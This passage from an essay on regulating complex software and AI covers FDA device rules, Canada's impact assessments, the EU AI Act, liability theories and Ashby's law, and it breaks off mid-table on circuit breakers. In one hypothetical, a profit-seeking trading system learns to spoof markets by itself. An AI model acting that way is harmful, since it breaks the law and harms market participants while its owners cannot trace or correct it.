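In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the law. Its 2022 guidance generally treated a program as a device if it gave the clinician a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets all the other conditions. So if the guideline supports a single drug for a patient, the cholesterol program no longer has to list worse ones too. The test of opacity remains, and software for emergencies still generally fails it because a clinician who must act within minutes has no time to review the recommendation.

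Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an emergency of this kind. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning score that the FDA had not reviewed, made by Epic, a supplier of medical records software. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The score missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and in about 88% of those the patient did not develop sepsis. Epic disputed how the researchers measured the score's performance.

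The score was a regression, a kind of model that people can read, but Epic kept the details secret. Its failure is evidence for independent testing before use, but hardly any evidence that complex techniques need more testing than simple ones. FDA review does not guarantee such testing either. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled at least once, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. Nobody has shown whether the opacity test makes patients safer, which would require comparing similar programs that pass and fail it.

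### Approving changes in advance

Retraining a medical device's neural network may make the device better or worse, and a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. If every update took months to approve, manufacturers would leave outdated models in use. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

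The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The device must keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn a program that finds strokes into one that finds tumours.

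Suppose a network finds 90% of strokes on brain scans, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it every year with images from new scanners. The protocol might allow a release only if the new version still finds at least 90% and raises no more false alarms. If the test includes only 100 stroke patients, the measured rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so an update with a true rate of only 86% could easily appear to pass. With 1,000 patients, the margin is about two points.

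Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a worse version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tries 20 of them on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of retries or hold back some test cases until the end.

Such a plan treats change as a separate problem, whatever technique the system uses. It would have helped the overseer of the language model that changed between March and April, because someone would have had to test the April version against criteria fixed beforehand. The plan depends on the manufacturer knowing in advance what kind of change to expect. That is reasonable for a network with one task, but much less so for a general-purpose model, where an update meant to improve one skill may alter many others. The plans are also too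 new for anyone to have compared the safety of devices with and without them.

### Scoring a government decision in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The directive covers rule-based systems as well as learning ones, so a system like Australia's Robodebt would have needed an assessment. Officials answer a questionnaire about the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Many answers are scored, and the total as a percentage of the maximum score determines the impact level.

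Suppose a department wants a neural network to decide claims for unemployment benefit. The officials judge that a wrong refusal is likely to be reversible (2 points) and that its effects could last for months (2). They expect moderate effects on people's rights (2), dignity and privacy (2) and health (2), and a high impact on their finances (3). These six answers about consequences add up to 13 points. The algorithm is difficult to interpret or explain, which adds 3 points, and it would add another 3 if the supplier also kept it as a trade secret.

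A published table of rules for the same claims would score the same 13 for consequences but nothing for opacity, which puts it 3 points below the network. That gap is small, since the whole questionnaire offers well over 100 points. Both systems also get points for replacing a human decision and for using personal information. Difficulty of explanation therefore changes the duties only when a system is already close to the boundary between two levels.

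| Level | Share of points | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None required | System may decide | No special approval |
| II | 26% to 50% | At least one | System may decide | No special approval |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76% to 100% | At least two | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

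If the benefits network's other answers put its score near the top of level II, the 3 points could push it into level III. The department would then have to leave the final decision on each claim to a member of staff and get approval from its most senior official. The rule table could still decide claims without staff. That is a large difference for 3 points to make, and giving staff the final decision is an awkward remedy, because staff who cannot understand the network are poorly placed to correct it.

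The department can also earn points for precautions, such as consulting outside experts and setting up a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80% of the available points, it may deduct 15% from its raw score. A system at 52% would fall to 44.2% and return to level II. Precautions can therefore cancel the whole effect of a system being hard to explain. This is defensible if they make errors easier to correct, but the department earns the points for having a procedure, whether or not it works.

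Adding points also means that opacity counts the same for every decision. A network that no one can explain gets 3 points whether it allocates parking permits or refuses people asylum. SR 26-2 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 handle this better. Under SR 26-2, a complex model with no material use needs little attention, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds nothing for AI that cannot affect a machine's safety.

Departments score themselves, but they must publish the results, so journalists and lawyers can challenge them. By 2025 departments had published only a few dozen assessments, while a federal register that opened in November of that year listed more than 400 uses of AI. Many of those uses involve no decisions about individuals, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rule.

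A score given before launch is a poor guide to later versions. In June 2022 an update to ArriveCAN, the app that travellers used to enter Canada during the pandemic, wrongly told about 10,000 vaccinated people to quarantine. The cause was an ordinary software error that testing each release might have caught. No one has published a comparison of wrong refusals, successful appeals or delays before and after departments began to use the assessment, so its effect on the people it is meant to protect is unknown.

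## Should legal duties depend on the technique or on the use?

Canada's directive applies to rule tables and neural networks alike, then adds a few points if a system is hard to explain. A law that covers every industry can likewise attach duties to a use, such as deciding who gets a benefit, or to a technique, such as machine learning. The EU's AI Act does both, and the two parts are not always consistent.

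### The case for technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law applies to an act or a harm whatever tools people use. A ban on fraud, for example, covers a forged letter and a chatbot equally. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the problems that new technology causes for existing law into four kinds. Lawmakers may need to restrict or encourage something new, courts may be unsure how an old rule applies, a rule may now cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. These problems are much older than machine learning. Examples in Bennett Moses's *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) include organ transplants, which raised questions for property law, and the rise of industry, which raised questions for accident law.

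In a 2013 article, Bennett Moses concluded that "technology" is a poor target for regulation. People care about injury or loss of privacy whatever causes it, so lawmakers should find and fix the specific gap that a technological change has opened in the law.

Such a gap appeared in Australia when the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter that seemed to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the office still claimed the interest. In 2018 the Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter was not a legal decision. An official had keyed details into a template, but nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. A rule that people may rely on official letters, however the office produces them, would have helped him. A special law for complex systems would not have, because the software was hardly more than a mail merge.

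Coglianese (2023) argues in *Regulating Machine Learning* that machine learning is too varied for one set of duties. An algorithm that a mathematician studies as a hobby harms no one. Coglianese would regulate algorithms by what they do, just as the American road safety agency sets standards for car parts because of what they do in a moving car. The same model may need different treatment even within one company. Meta, for example, uses its image classifiers both to flag harmful posts and to recommend posts. An "algorithm" is also often several programs that developers keep replacing, so a label based on technique could go out of date while the use stayed the same.

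Coglianese would leave most of this regulation to existing agencies, because no single AI agency could know enough about share trading, medical devices and cars. He doubts existing agencies could tell firms exactly how to train their models. They could set performance targets instead, but only where they can measure the result, which is hard when the target is "fair" or "explainable". He therefore favours rules that make each firm identify its own risks, test for them and keep records. Such rules have reduced risks in other industries, though he warns that firms can come to treat compliance as mere paperwork.

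He accepts that opacity makes machine learning distinctive. His argument is mainly about which uses to regulate and who should regulate them, so it is consistent with stricter requirements for opaque systems than for transparent ones with the same use.

Some American writers would go further. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on general law, because people forecast technology badly and early statutes can lead to biased enforcement or let the regulated companies capture the regulator. But a badly drafted law about uses would have the same faults. General law also usually applies only after harm has occurred, and the victim then has to prove what happened.

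### Tutt's scale of algorithms

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that victims would often be unable to prove their case. In his view, courts know roughly what careless driving is but have no settled idea of a careless algorithm. They would also struggle to trace a harm to its cause. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the reason could be a programming error, biased training data or chance. Responsibility could be hard to assign too, because one company may write the code, another may sell the training data, and a third company's staff may confirm the results.

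People have evolved to guess what other people will do, but not what algorithms will do. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, yet answered "Toronto" when the category was US cities. Its makers could suggest several explanations but were not sure which was right.

Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how predictable, explainable and intelligent they are, and offered this scale as one possibility.

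| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Only follows predetermined instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain how it varies |
| 2 | Black box | Has emergent properties that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

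The agency would not scrutinize most algorithms. For the rest, it could set standards, require disclosure to outside experts or the public, or require approval before sale. It could also approve a system only for limited use. For example, a self-driving program might be legal only on motorways, with penalties for using it elsewhere.

One of Tutt's sample standards would require self-driving cars to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. Even with no fatal accidents, the manufacturer would need about 265 million miles of driving to show that its cars met the standard (3 / 1.13 × 100 million). A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take more than five years to cover that distance, and a major software update might require the manufacturer to start again. The standard is technology-neutral, since it would suit a car that followed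 hand-written rules equally well. The technique matters only in deciding which algorithms the agency examines.

The scale is a poor basis for that decision. A frozen neural network can be fully deterministic, always giving the same photograph the same label, but Tutt clearly means to class it as a black box. The top two types measure capability, not complexity. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted with both a person and the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. That makes GPT-4.5 a candidate for Type 3, but an overseer cannot learn from that how much harm the model could do or how hard it is to test. Robodebt's averaging would be Type 0, at the other end of the scale. Tutt wanted the agency to consider danger as well, but meant to leave predictable algorithms alone.

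Like London, Tutt compared opaque algorithms with drugs, and he modelled the agency on the FDA. Both of his main historical examples support testing before sale, but only one supports extra testing for products that are hard to understand. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a known poison, without testing its toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children. An ordinary toxicity test would have prevented the deaths. Thalidomide is better evidence for his argument, because its makers had not foreseen that it would cause birth defects. The FDA held up approval for a year while it questioned the company's claims, and the defects became known during that time. Thousands of children were born with severe disabilities worldwide, but only a handful in the United States.

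Tutt and Coglianese disagree most directly about who should regulate. Tutt points out that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and that two agencies could treat it inconsistently or both neglect it. Coglianese replies, in effect, that the car and the aircraft differ more than their software does. Coglianese does allow for a central group of specialists, which could help existing agencies without taking over their powers.

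### Bathaee's sliding scale of liability

Under American law, liability for a harm often depends on what a person intended or could have foreseen. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these tests can fail when the decision came from a system that nobody understands.

In financial trading, for example, a programmer might write instructions for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them and is an offence to which Sarao pleaded guilty. The code would then be evidence of intent. But a learning system whose only goal is profit might discover spoofing by itself. Its owner never intended to spoof, and a court may be unable to establish why the system cancelled its orders.

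Opacity can also defeat legal claims brought by a system's owner. Suppose an investment fund's model buys shares in a company that has lied about its research. To win a claim for fraud, the fund may have to prove that it relied on the lie, but the model might have given that information no weight. An expert could test this by changing the information and seeing whether the model still buys, but only if the fund kept a copy of the model as it was on the day of the purchase.

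Bathaee distinguishes two degrees of opacity. An expert can probe a weak black box and roughly rank the factors that influence its output, but cannot do even that with a strong one. He concedes that these are idealisations, and the strong kind must be rare, because anyone with a working copy can change an input and see what happens to the output.

He rejects a general rule requiring transparency because it might prohibit the most capable systems, make regulators the judges of design, and burden small firms with costs that large ones can afford. He also rejects strict liability (liability without fault) as a general rule. Strict liability is supposed to encourage developers to take precautions and buy insurance, but he thinks they can do neither for harms they cannot predict. He would instead make liability depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it.

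| | Transparent | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | Using a system without understanding it counts as evidence of intent and of what the user could foresee |
| Less supervision | The maker or user is liable for negligence, for example in testing or monitoring | The maker or user bears the risk of the system's opacity |

Under this scheme, a trader who watched a black box cancel thousands of orders and did not intervene could be liable for wilful blindness. If the firm let the system trade unattended, the court would ask whether some kind of harm was conceivable when the firm deployed it, not whether anyone could have predicted that it would learn to spoof. This change is sensible because otherwise a firm could escape liability by knowing as little as possible about its own system.

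The scheme is only partly an alternative to strict liability, because Bathaee accepts that liability for an autonomous black box in a dangerous setting would be equivalent to strict liability in practice. His doubts about insurance would then apply there too, though they may be exaggerated. Insurers can set premiums from how often houses burn, without foreseeing how each fire will start. The main difficulty is pricing insurance for a new kind of system that has no accident record.

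The supervision axis also allows the evasion that Green describes. A company could move into a milder category by having an employee approve every result. A court would have to look at how often the employee overruled the system and whether the employee had time to check each result.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead people about whether liability law works. In Kim's view, the harm comes through an application that people chose to build and use, and the main difficulty is that many people contributed to it. This fits many cases better than Bathaee's comparison of AI with an employee. For example, a hospital's purchase of an untested diagnostic model is an ordinary decision that a court can examine without knowing how the model works. Kim's argument is less helpful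 to a patient who has to show that a defect caused a particular wrong diagnosis.

### What the EU counts as AI

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human supervision possible. But these duties apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by technique.

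The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI by listing techniques, including statistical methods and systems of encoded rules. The final Act instead defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", works with some autonomy and can influence its surroundings. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define inference mainly by how developers built the system. A system qualifies if they used machine learning, or if it reasons from knowledge that experts encoded. Producing an output from an input is not enough, since any calculator does that. The system need not keep learning in use, so a neural network that is fixed after training counts.

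The guidelines then describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling. Examples are a database search for last month's customers and an ordinary spreadsheet.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a formula. The reason given is that they apply predefined rules and do not learn from data.
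- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation speed up an established calculation, such as a weather simulation. They may use machine learning, but the Commission's reason is that they improve computing performance without adjusting their decision-making "in an intelligent way". It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system belongs here.
- Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. The Commission accepts that some are technically machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance.

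If a European authority used the four systems from the food assistance example, the table of written rules would be basic data processing, so the high-risk duties would not apply to it. The neural network and the language-model agent would both be AI systems, and they would be high-risk if they decided who was eligible. The company that provides the agent's language model would have separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

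The regression is harder to classify. The guidelines name linear and logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, which a supplier could read as excluding these methods in every use. But the guidelines also count fraud detection trained on labelled cases as AI, and a regression can do that. The better reading is that a regression which decides eligibility is an AI system, because its weights come from data and determine the decision.

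A rule table could also count as AI. The guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though people wrote their rules, because the programs combine those rules to reach a conclusion. MYCIN would therefore probably qualify, and so might Sergot's version of the British Nationality Act. If a programmer rewrote that Act as a fixed series of if-then steps, the new program might be exempt even if it gave each applicant the same answer as Sergot's.

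The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Until it does, a supplier and a national authority could reasonably disagree about whether the definition covers one of the most common statistical methods in public administration.

### Are age and poor performance good reasons for an exemption?

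The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to these reasons as soon as the Commission published the guidelines. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls it "bizarre" to treat years of use as a sign that a system is not AI. It also argues that the Act's preamble requires only learning, reasoning or modelling, so a regression that learns from data goes beyond basic data processing. In its view, the guidelines exclude regression only when it helps with optimisation, not when it decides who receives a benefit. The Commission kept the disputed wording when it formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025.

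Years of use have some value as evidence, provided the use was similar. Under IEC 61508, dependable failure data can help a part qualify as simple, and engineers get such data from experience. But shops may have used averages to forecast demand for decades, and an official can't learn from this whether an average is a fair way to estimate someone's income. A technique's age may therefore justify less testing for a particular use, but it is a poor reason to exempt the technique.

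Modest performance is a worse reason for an exemption. Suppose two models estimate which claimants earn too much for a benefit. One is wrong about 5% of them, and the other, which does no better than guessing the average, is wrong about 20%. Excluding the second "due to its performance" would put lighter duties on the model that makes four times as many mistakes. The Commission's examples are mostly harmless baselines, such as predicting a store's daily sales. Exempting those makes sense, but they are harmless because of what they are used for.

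Complex software that does not learn can also share many of AI's risks. Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, followed instructions that programmers wrote. Its faults could make money seem to be missing from a branch, and more than 900 people who ran branches were convicted on evidence from the system. They could not inspect its records well enough to find the cause. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

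Horizon was large, opaque to its users and prone to faults that its makers struggled to trace, but the AI Act's definition would probably still exclude it. An exemption for rule-based software therefore covers some complex systems as well as some harmful simple ones.

Other laws fill part of the gap. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, whatever the technique. However, it does not require the accuracy tests and event logs that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Extending those duties to all software would be expensive, since every payroll program and booking form would need a classification. Extending them only to software that makes decisions in the Act's high-risk areas would cover the benefits table but not the booking form.

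### The delayed timetable

These distinctions still have little practical effect because most of the high-risk duties have not started. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and kept 2 August as the start date for the transparency duties, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first bans |
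| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and transparency rules for older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

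AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, describes the two new bans, which cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says that companies whose content generators were on sale before August 2026 had until December to comply with the transparency rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2028 as the end of the main rollout.

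The delay was meant to allow more time for standards, tools and guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is a fair reason, because a supplier cannot easily show that a network is accurate enough until there is an agreed way to measure accuracy. But the delay also means that a European benefits office could use the neural network for another year without the Act's high-risk duties. Systems already on the market when those duties start stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. An office might therefore put off a useful repair to keep an old system exempt.

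### When complexity makes a defect hard to prove

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), complexity affects only what an injured person has to prove. Manufacturers are liable for defects whether or not they were careless, as they have been in Europe since the 1980s. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product.

Suppose a robotic lawnmower that recognises obstacles with a neural network injures a child. The parents would normally have to prove that the mower was defective, that the child was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. If they have a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the mower's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the mower was defective. The same presumption applies if the mower did not comply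 with a safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The parents may receive thousands of pages of data and still be unable to show what went wrong. If proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, they need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. They might do this with evidence that the mower had failed to stop for small objects before. They do not have to explain how the network works. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, perhaps with logs showing that someone had disabled the camera.

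This rule avoids most of the AI Act's problems with definitions. It covers a complicated drug or a rule-based insulin pump as well as a neural network, and a judge decides in each case whether the proof is too difficult. It also addresses what is opaque to the injured person, who has far less information than the manufacturer. Bathaee wanted courts to relax tests of causation for black boxes, and the directive does something similar without first classifying the technology.

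How much the presumption helps will depend on the country. German judges must normally be convinced of a fact, so requiring claimants to show only that a defect is likely could make a large difference. In Ireland, claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little.

The directive also leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A household wrongly refused a benefit could not use it, nor could someone who had repaid a false shortfall in Horizon. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

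Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The victim of a truly unexpected failure may therefore bear the loss even after proving the defect. The defence exists to protect innovation, but it is hardest to justify where victims of complex systems have the strongest case for protection.

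### Can the law define complexity?

Lawmakers need a test that two inspectors would apply in the same way, and none of the obvious ones is satisfactory. Program length is easy to measure, but the Therac-25's software was short and still hard to test. The number of learned weights is of little use for judging a system in which several small programs interact. The definition of "machine learning" is also unsettled, and Coglianese notes that experts disagree about whether it includes standard regression.

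Opacity has the same problem. Bathaee classes support vector machines, which sort cases by drawing a boundary between two groups, as black boxes when they use dozens of variables. With two variables, such as height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph, but nobody can picture it in sixty dimensions. But if the boundary is straight, the machine only adds up weighted variables, as a regression does, and a clerk could check the sum by hand. Whether it counts as opaque depends on whether the law requires that people be able to visualise the rule or to recalculate the result.

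A firm can also change its paperwork or its product to avoid stricter duties. Suppose a company trains a neural network on old benefit cases, then uses a second program to turn the network's behaviour into a list of 200 rules. An employee approves the list, and the company sells it as rules written by people. The European Commission's test, which looks at how developers built the system, should still cover it because the rules came from data. But an inspector cannot tell that from the list alone and would need records of how it was developed.

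Language models make the question harder. If a language model turns a benefits law into ordinary code and officials correct every line, it is unclear whether people alone defined the rules. If AI regulation treated the finished program as AI, the heavy duties would discourage a method that lets officials decide individual cases without complex AI.

Definitions based on use are open to the same tactics. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits for automated hiring tools, but only for those that substantially assist or replace human judgement. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell because each employer decided for itself whether its tool was covered. Under the AI Act, a supplier could similarly say that a system does only preparatory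 work for an official, which can take it out of the high-risk category unless it profiles people.

A vague legal test can still work, and courts apply phrases such as "reasonable care" every day. But vagueness does more damage when the test decides whether a law applies at all. If a supplier wrongly persuades an authority that its model is not AI, none of the high-risk duties apply. A bank that underrates a model's complexity under SR 26-2 may test it too little, but the model stays on the bank's list of models and a later review can correct the mistake.

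Lawmakers could reduce the gaming by putting the burden of proof on the supplier, as DO-254 does for aircraft hardware. A product would count as complex until its supplier showed, with tests and analysis, that its behaviour was fully predictable. A company that could not document where its rules came from would lose the lighter treatment. The benefits table might pass this test and avoid the extra work required for unpredictable systems. It should still be subject to the duties that exist because people depend on the payment, such as a check that its rules are lawful and a working appeal.

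## Do complex systems need complex oversight or simple limits?

After deciding which systems to oversee more strictly, lawmakers must choose how to oversee them. A complex system might need detailed rules and specialist inspectors, or a few crude limits that work whatever goes wrong. A theorem from cybernetics seems to support detailed rules, while the record of banks in the 2008 financial crisis seems to support crude limits.

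### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained the theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a game on a grid. A disturbance sets the row. The regulator sees the row, then picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. A good regulator keeps the number of different outcomes small, as a thermostat does when it holds a room at one temperature while the weather changes.

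Ashby assumes that if the regulator always responded in the same way, every disturbance would have a different outcome. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. With 64 kinds of disturbance and 8 possible responses, any one outcome can cover at most 8 disturbances, so covering all 64 takes at least 8 outcomes. With 16 responses the minimum would be 4, and the same outcome every time would be possible only with at least 64 responses.

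This is arithmetic, so no new device can avoid it, but its assumptions do not always hold. If an outcome can appear up to 4 times in a column, the minimum falls to 64/(4 × 8), or 2. Ashby compares a fencer without armour, who has to see each thrust coming and parry it, with a tortoise. The tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to much the same small disturbance without any information about the attacker. Even an active defence can be simple. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often.

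It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from Ashby's law that an agency needs a separate rule for every way a system can fail. The law limits how many outcomes there are and is silent on how bad they are. Eight outcomes may all be acceptable, and a single one may be a disaster. Some responses also have the same result for many disturbances. Cutting the power stops a factory press whether the cause was a software error or a broken sensor, so one response can cover the whole list. (It would not help an aircraft in flight.)

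Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how well an agency can supervise a system by matching its response to each type of failure. The agency needs enough different responses, and it must learn which failure is happening in time to act. An inspector who receives a report every three months cannot respond in time to a fault that spreads in minutes, as in the Flash Crash.

Ashby thought the main difficulty in regulating a system was the variety of the disturbances, not size in itself. That variety is sometimes smaller than it looks. For example, a power failure, three sensor failures and two other faults, each present or absent, could make 2^6, or 64, combinations. But if the sensors all fail exactly when the power does, only 2^3, or 8, combinations are possible, and 8 responses may be enough. The regulator can find this out only by learning how the parts depend on one another. Opacity therefore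 makes oversight harder, because it hides the patterns that would let a small agency manage a large system.

### The dog and the frisbee

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) argues that financial regulators had tried too hard to match the complexity of the financial system with complex rules. Andrew Haldane was then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, where Vasileios Madouros was an economist. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without calculating the effects of wind and spin, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant.

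Their argument depends on the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. A detailed rule contains many numbers that someone has to estimate from past data. If there is little data, the estimates will reflect chance patterns in the sample, and the rule will fit the past well but predict badly. They cite research on investment in which dividing money equally among assets did better than a strategy that calculated the best mixture. The calculated strategy needed more than 250 years of data to come out ahead.

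Bank rules had become more complex. The first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. The second, in 2004, was 347 pages long and encouraged banks to use their own risk models. A large bank might now need several million calculations to work out its required capital, although a typical model of loan losses used only 20 to 30 years of data.

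Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by the bank's total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but first multiplies each asset by a weight for its riskiness. For example, a bank with $4 billion of capital might hold $50 billion of government bonds weighted at 0% and $50 billion of business loans weighted at 100%. Its leverage ratio is 4/100, or 4%, and its risk-weighted ratio is 4/50, or 8%.

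Haldane and Madouros tested which ratio, measured before the crisis, was better at predicting which banks would fail.

| Banks | Failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 worldwide, each with over $100 billion in assets | 37 | Clear link with failure | No clear link |
| About 8,500 in the United States, mostly small | 442 | No clear link | Clear link with failure |

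Among the large banks, those that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived. The simplest measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much as the official risk-weighted ratio. Guarding against failure in this group would have required a leverage ratio above 7%, compared with the 3% minimum in the third Basel agreement.

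The second row does not fit the argument well. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for small banks because their risks are easier to measure. Another explanation they mention is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. This may have led them to buy riskier assets, whose added risk the ratio does not measure. If so, the simple measure predicted well among the large banks partly because fewer of them had a reason to game it.

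To decide between these explanations, they built prediction models from random samples of the American banks and tested them on other banks. With a sample of 100, a model with five indicators did worse than any of the indicators alone, and even worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. With 1,000, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity (how much cash and easily sold assets a bank had). This is good evidence that extra detail can make predictions worse. But a supervisor in 2006 would have had to know in advance to choose liquidity.

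### How well the argument has held up

The main objection to a simple ratio is that banks can game it. A bank needs the same capital for a safe bond as for a risky loan of the same size, so it can take more risk without breaking the rule. Banks had already found ways round the first Basel Accord. In a later speech published by the BIS (an organisation of central banks), Haldane recounts that regulators felt the Accord's coarse weights had let risk move into asset categories with lower weights. Regulators adopted the detailed rules partly because simple ones had failed.

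Haldane and Madouros therefore wanted regulators to give the two ratios a more equal role, so that a bank that manipulates one may still fail the other. They also wanted to remove banks' internal models from the rules. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) continued the research and concluded more cautiously that simple methods can "sometimes" do better, especially when data are scarce. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, considers the final version of the third Basel agreement a step towards simplicity. The agreement keeps internal models but limits how far they can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

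Neither ratio fully reflected the losses that led to Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023. The bank had a leverage ratio of about 8% at the end of 2022, above the level that would have protected large banks in 2008. But rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bonds carried little risk of default, and accounting rules had kept most of the losses out of the leverage ratio.

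Haldane and Madouros conclude that "you do not fight complexity with complexity". This conflicts with Ashby's law only if the regulator has to diagnose a problem before responding. The capital a bank is required to hold absorbs a loss whether the cause is bad mortgages, fraud or a spreadsheet error, so the supervisor need not know in advance which it will be.

### Circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker needs even less information about the system it controls. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and the present thresholds date from 2013. The exchanges compare the S&P 500 share index with the previous day's close.

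| Fall in the index | Level if the last close was 6,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | The same again |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

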